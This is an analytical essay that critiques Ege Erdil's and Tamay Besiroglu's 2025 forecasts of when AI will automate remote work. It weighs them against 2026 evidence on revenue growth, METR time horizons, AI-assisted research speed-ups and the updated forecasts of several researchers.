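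If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, which Erdil thought unrealistic. Since early 2023 the company had been adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and if that linear growth continued, reaching $20 trillion would take some 250 years. He thought this far too pessimistic and settled on a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% under linear growth.

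A simple example shows how much the date depends on that percentage. Revenue has to double seven times to grow from about $156 billion a year to $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, the second takes 1.43 years, the third 2.04, and so on.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
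| 20% | 15 |
| 25% | 19 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% | 127 |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure affects the date but not the conclusion that full automation is decades away, which would follow from "anything pricing in some slowdown". The table does not support this, since a 10% fall gives ten years and a 20% fall gives fifteen. His median of 20 years requires a fall of about 25%.

The expected slowdown accounts for about 13 of the 20 years. Moravec's paradox helps explain why AI should not speed up its own progress enough to cancel the slowdown, but it is not used in the calculation. Erdil expects a feedback loop in which AI's output pays for more chips, factories and data, but he thinks the loop can start only after AI has automated much of the economy, too late to bring the date forward. Full automation of remote work within ten years is roughly what would happen if revenue growth did not slow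 at all, and he gave it a chance of about 30%.

The slowdown has good precedents. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and by Erdil's reckoning has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites investors' data on fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half with each doubling. Nvidia also fits this pattern, at least until late 2025. Epoch AI's record of its accounts shows roughly linear growth in data-centre revenue, with $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024, $115.3 billion in the next year, and $131.4 billion in the nine months after that.

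AI companies' own revenue growth sped up. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $105 billion in August 2026. Under Erdil's rule, those four doublings would have cut the growth rate to about a quarter of what it was, but it rose from 3.1-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 7.5-fold in 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a threshold in late 2025 and set off a burst of growth that will fade, as happened after ChatGPT. Anthropic's latest figures look a little like such a fade. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, then to about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At the pace of the second rise, revenue would double in nine or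 ten months, which is still faster than the one-year doubling at the start of the table.

Two readers questioned the trend in comments on Sharmake's repost of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that Nvidia's revenue measures what people put into AI, not the work AI does. The other thought revenue had grown so fast because chip factories switched from other customers to AI companies, which they can do only once, and expected the trend to break between 2027 and 2033.

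The revenue target is just as uncertain as the slowdown. AI that replaced $20 trillion of labour would probably sell for much less than that, because otherwise few employers would switch. One reader assumed that AI companies would keep a tenth of the value and that their revenue, about $20 billion in 2025, would continue to triple every year. They would then reach the necessary $2 trillion in late 2029. Even Nvidia's revenue, with growth slowing by 30% per doubling, would reach $2 trillion in six or seven years.

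It is also odd that Erdil extrapolated from revenue at all, because his March essay had warned that extrapolation leads forecasters to underestimate AI. It recommended reasoning from the brain for tasks that AI can't yet do, which included much of remote work. His one defence is that revenue is at least a trend in AI's economic effects, whereas the "impressiveness" that others extrapolate has no units and no known endpoint.

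### Automating AI research first

This argument assumes that AI has to spread through the economy before its progress can speed up. Patel raised the obvious objection with both guests, that companies may need to automate only the research that improves AI. That research relies on coding and reasoning, which AI learned early. Automated researchers would find ways to run AI with less compute, so the same chips could run more copies of them and more experiments. Forecasters use the term "software-only singularity" for this feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software very fast while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. If it works, the paradox no longer implies a long wait, because AI could use the skills it learned early to develop the later ones.

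Erdil and Besiroglu first replied that research is much more than coding. Besiroglu said that models could solve a problem neatly isolated from its context, but were bad at judging which research directions would prove useful years later. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. Patel objected that reasoning models had existed for only about six months. Their evidence was about the models of early 2025, so it is a weak basis for a forecast reaching to 2045.

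Their other reply was that progress depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. Besiroglu noted that algorithms for traditional software have improved by about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware, and that progress in AI algorithms sped up when spending on compute did. New methods also tend to come from companies with many chips rather than universities. Several of the most important methods were ways of using hardware better. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, suits chips that do many operations at once.

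This evidence is suggestive at best. Companies with many chips also hire many researchers, so it is hard to separate their effects. An idea about using hardware well also may not have taken much hardware to find. Patel mentioned a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third of their usual progress. Erdil answered that an individual can borrow discoveries from others who still have their chips, and nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry loses its chips. He compared AI research to an army, which will not get far with only 100 soldiers even if its leaders are brilliant.

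One reader found a gap in this argument. Erdil and Besiroglu presumably agree that progress would slow a lot if human researchers became much slower. If so, they need to explain why faster researchers would help so little, and why today's balance between researchers and chips would happen to be near the point where more thinking stops helping. Another reader noted that customers can already pay extra to run a model over ten times faster. A company could buy that speed for its own research long before anyone could afford it for all remote work.

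In the essay, Erdil added that many software advances seem to work only at large scale, so they might run out if compute stopped growing. He conceded that his arguments "are not very strong", and that if they fail, a software-only singularity is about as likely as not. He put the chance of one in the next decade at roughly 10%, defining it as a tenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress that lasts at least a few months while the world's compute no more than doubles. If the chance is 50% when his arguments fail and zero when they hold, his 10% estimate implies that he was about 80% confident in arguments he called not very strong. Besiroglu told Patel that if AGI did arrive in 2027, the chance of such a singularity would be "quite high", because compute would not have had time to grow much.

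The essay is consistent with Erdil's December 2024 list, although the two seem to conflict. The list put the abstract reasoning parts of AI research among the first tasks to be automated. In April 2025 he was writing about the whole job of an AI researcher, which he thought should not be much easier to automate than remote work in general. He may not have changed his mind in the four months between the two.

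But the distinction does not answer Patel's objection, because research can speed up before AI does all of it. If AI instantly did half of a researcher's work, the whole job would take half as long, and if it did nine-tenths, a tenth as long, provided that experiments kept up. The speedup therefore depends on how much work is left to the researcher, which Erdil did not estimate. One reader accepted that AI research is no easier to automate than other remote work, but still expected AI companies to automate it first because they most want to and have the most data and expertise for it. In his own list, Erdil had named the lack of good data as the only obstacle.

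## What happened by December 2026, and how the forecasts moved

In April 2025, Erdil doubted that AI would soon automate its own research, partly because he had never seen a reasoning model come up with an interesting mathematical concept. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

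The order of events fits Moravec's paradox. In December 2024 Erdil predicted that the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics would be among the first work AI automated, and AI reached the top level in mathematics while it was still poor at much of an office assistant's work.

His judgement of AI's creativity has held up much worse. Mathematicians had been trying their own ideas on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the idea that finally worked is unlikely to bore them, though a proof is arguably not a concept and Alpöge shares the credit for this one. He had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics once before, as he admitted in his conversation with Barnett. The remaining reasons to think AI research will be hard to automate are that it needs good judgement about what to work on, and chips for experiments.

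### Long tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If it had doubled every seven months, the rate Patel had quoted to Erdil, it would have been only about seven hours by then. At the 3.6-month pace, it would reach a working month in the second half of 2027 and a working year in about autumn 2028.

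The exact number of hours is uncertain. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known, even though few or no people completed some of the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours might really be as low as 12 or as high as 62. This matters little for forecasting because a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress at the current pace. It would be more serious if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, since that could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

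Even people close to the measurements have trouble interpreting them. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

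These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so Erdil's complaint that METR has to choose compact tasks with a clear score still applies to the headline figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks METR has tried that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Long-horizon coherence has improved very quickly in software, but a 27-hour horizon there is weak evidence that models can complete a 27-hour task in, say, human resources.

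### The tests named in April 2025

Besiroglu's main test was whether AI could finish a new Steam game it knew nothing about. AI had apparently not passed it by late November 2026. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) counts how quickly people master unfamiliar video games as one of the key differences between them and current AI. Erdil still treated beating any Steam game as a prediction for the following year.

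OpenAI was also far from meeting Besiroglu's revenue test of $500 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion.

AI also still lags at everyday office work. Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. A video editor has to watch hours of footage, notice what is dull, and keep the whole episode in mind while cutting it. Besiroglu listed roughly these abilities as missing in 2025. Patel, who largely agrees with Erdil about what is hard for AI, thinks it is still worse than people at almost everything, and that the well-scoped coding it does well is a small fraction of an IT sector that makes up about 1% of the economy.

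### Skills that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers another explanation for this pattern, one that doesn't involve evolution. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering), he argues that AI advances fastest where answers are easy and cheap to check. During training, developers can reward correct answers automatically. When the model is later put to work, it can recover from its mistakes by writing and running its own tests and fixing whatever fails, for as long as someone pays for the computing.

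Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of his guidance, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor and he had to remind the AI to keep going. He also gave it a research task, to improve something that experts had already optimised well. It made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

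In March 2026 he estimated that AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks at the time. He had expected it to be four times as long. He thought the horizon on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies was only a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

These differences fit poorly with Besiroglu's way of counting, which treated long-horizon coherence as a single unlock that AI either had or lacked. Greenblatt's results suggest that the same model can stay on course for months of work on one project and for a few days on another, depending on whether it can tell that it has gone wrong. Claude's two days in Mount Moon seem similar, since nothing in the cave showed it when it had taken a wrong turn.

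The two explanations make the same prediction for mathematics and most programming, because both skills are recent and have answers that a computer can check. Their predictions differ for philosophy. Judging an argument is about as recent a skill as proving a theorem, people differ greatly in it, and there is plenty of philosophical writing to learn from, so by Erdil's criteria AI should have acquired the skill early. But nobody can easily check the answer, and METR found AI worse than people at it. The predictions also differ for senior management. Erdil put much of it on his early list, while Greenblatt's explanation implies that it should come late, because the results of a decision may take years to appear.

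Video games are evidence for the opposite conclusion. It is easy to check whether a player has won a game, and a computer can replay it thousands of times, yet people still learn new games much faster than AI does. Erdil can explain this by the long evolutionary history of perception and agency. Greenblatt could reply that the Steam test doesn't allow practice on the game being tested, which removes half the benefit of easy checking. That is reasonable, but people taking the same test don't get to practice either.

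Both explanations are probably partly right, and they imply very different dates. Nobody can change how long evolution worked on a skill, but companies can make a skill easier to check by building simulators and graders, as Mechanize set out to do. If it and its competitors can turn most office work into tasks a computer can score, the missing abilities could arrive within years. But Greenblatt himself thinks taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to act on its own, because taste comes mostly from the initial training on huge amounts of text and carries over poorly from one field to another.

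### AI research speeds up

The weakest part of the 2025 argument was its answer to Patel's objection that AI might speed up AI research first. The best evidence on that objection now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to help from AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reported that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

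Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. They conclude that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been below 4%.

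All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

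Lifland and colleagues support the date with several calculations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027.

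The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on data from a single company and METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecasters. It also depends on the estimated speed-up. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's share of it is only about 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for May 2026. AI's contribution would then have hardly grown in six months, and there would be little reason to move the date.

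Even so, the result counts against Erdil and Besiroglu, because research at one company doubled in speed while AI still did a small part of the economy's work and before it could do a researcher's whole job. Patel had suggested that research could speed up this way. The doubling is far short of the tenfold acceleration Erdil used to define a software-only singularity.

### The forecasts of November 2026

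Erdil and Besiroglu had both joined Google DeepMind after its deal with Mechanize. On 27 November 2026, Erdil returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast, this time with Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040 but does not define the term. If it means only remote work, Erdil's forecast has moved five years earlier since April 2025, when he put that milestone at 2045. If it also includes physical jobs, his forecast has moved by more, because that milestone is harder.

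Erdil's estimate has kept falling, from 40 years in November 2023 to 20 in April 2025 and about 13 now. He had told Barnett that he had not revised it often enough to show a bias, but that is harder to defend now that he has lowered it again.

His estimate of the chance of a software-only singularity has changed much more. In 2025 he gave it roughly 10% over a decade, or about 1% a year. He now gives it 10% to 20% over the next three years, or 3% to 7% a year. His definition is at least as demanding as before, something like ten years of progress in six months. He told Patel that the evidence didn't justify a higher probability. Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50% likely, and both men consider this their main disagreement.

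Erdil's forecast therefore gives the next two years more weight than his median date of 2040 suggests. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. If such an explosion would soon lead to full automation, the other 30 percentage points needed to reach his median are spread over more than a decade. He had reasoned the same way in 2025, when he thought a breakthrough was most likely while compute was growing fastest.

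By 2027 Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam and to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both predictions fit poorly with his earlier argument. In 2025 both men had said that success at unfamiliar games would change their views. Erdil now expects that success within about a year, yet he expects full automation to take another 13. Presumably he thinks further gaps will appear once these have closed, as he told Barnett they tend to. Folding laundry takes the sort of dexterity he expected to come late. It is much simpler than plumbing or surgery, so the prediction does not contradict his 2024 list, but it does mean he expects AI to acquire an evolutionarily old physical skill well before it can do the last of the office work.

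Patel has moved further than Erdil. In 2025 he was asking why full automation should take so long, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic abilities to learn, but he thinks AI that is narrowly good at research could help fix this. In his view, AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new game. AI could improve those results, and the better learning methods would then help with everything else, as the transformer did after researchers invented it for translation. Patel imagines the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 happening again in a single year.

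Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that the hard part is choosing a measure that AI cannot game and building the data to go with it. Patel answered with a study he had funded of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. This is a good answer for text, but Erdil and Besiroglu thought the missing data was records of agents making and carrying out plans, and there are far fewer of those to filter. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful also supports Wu, because researchers decide what to measure when they design evaluations.
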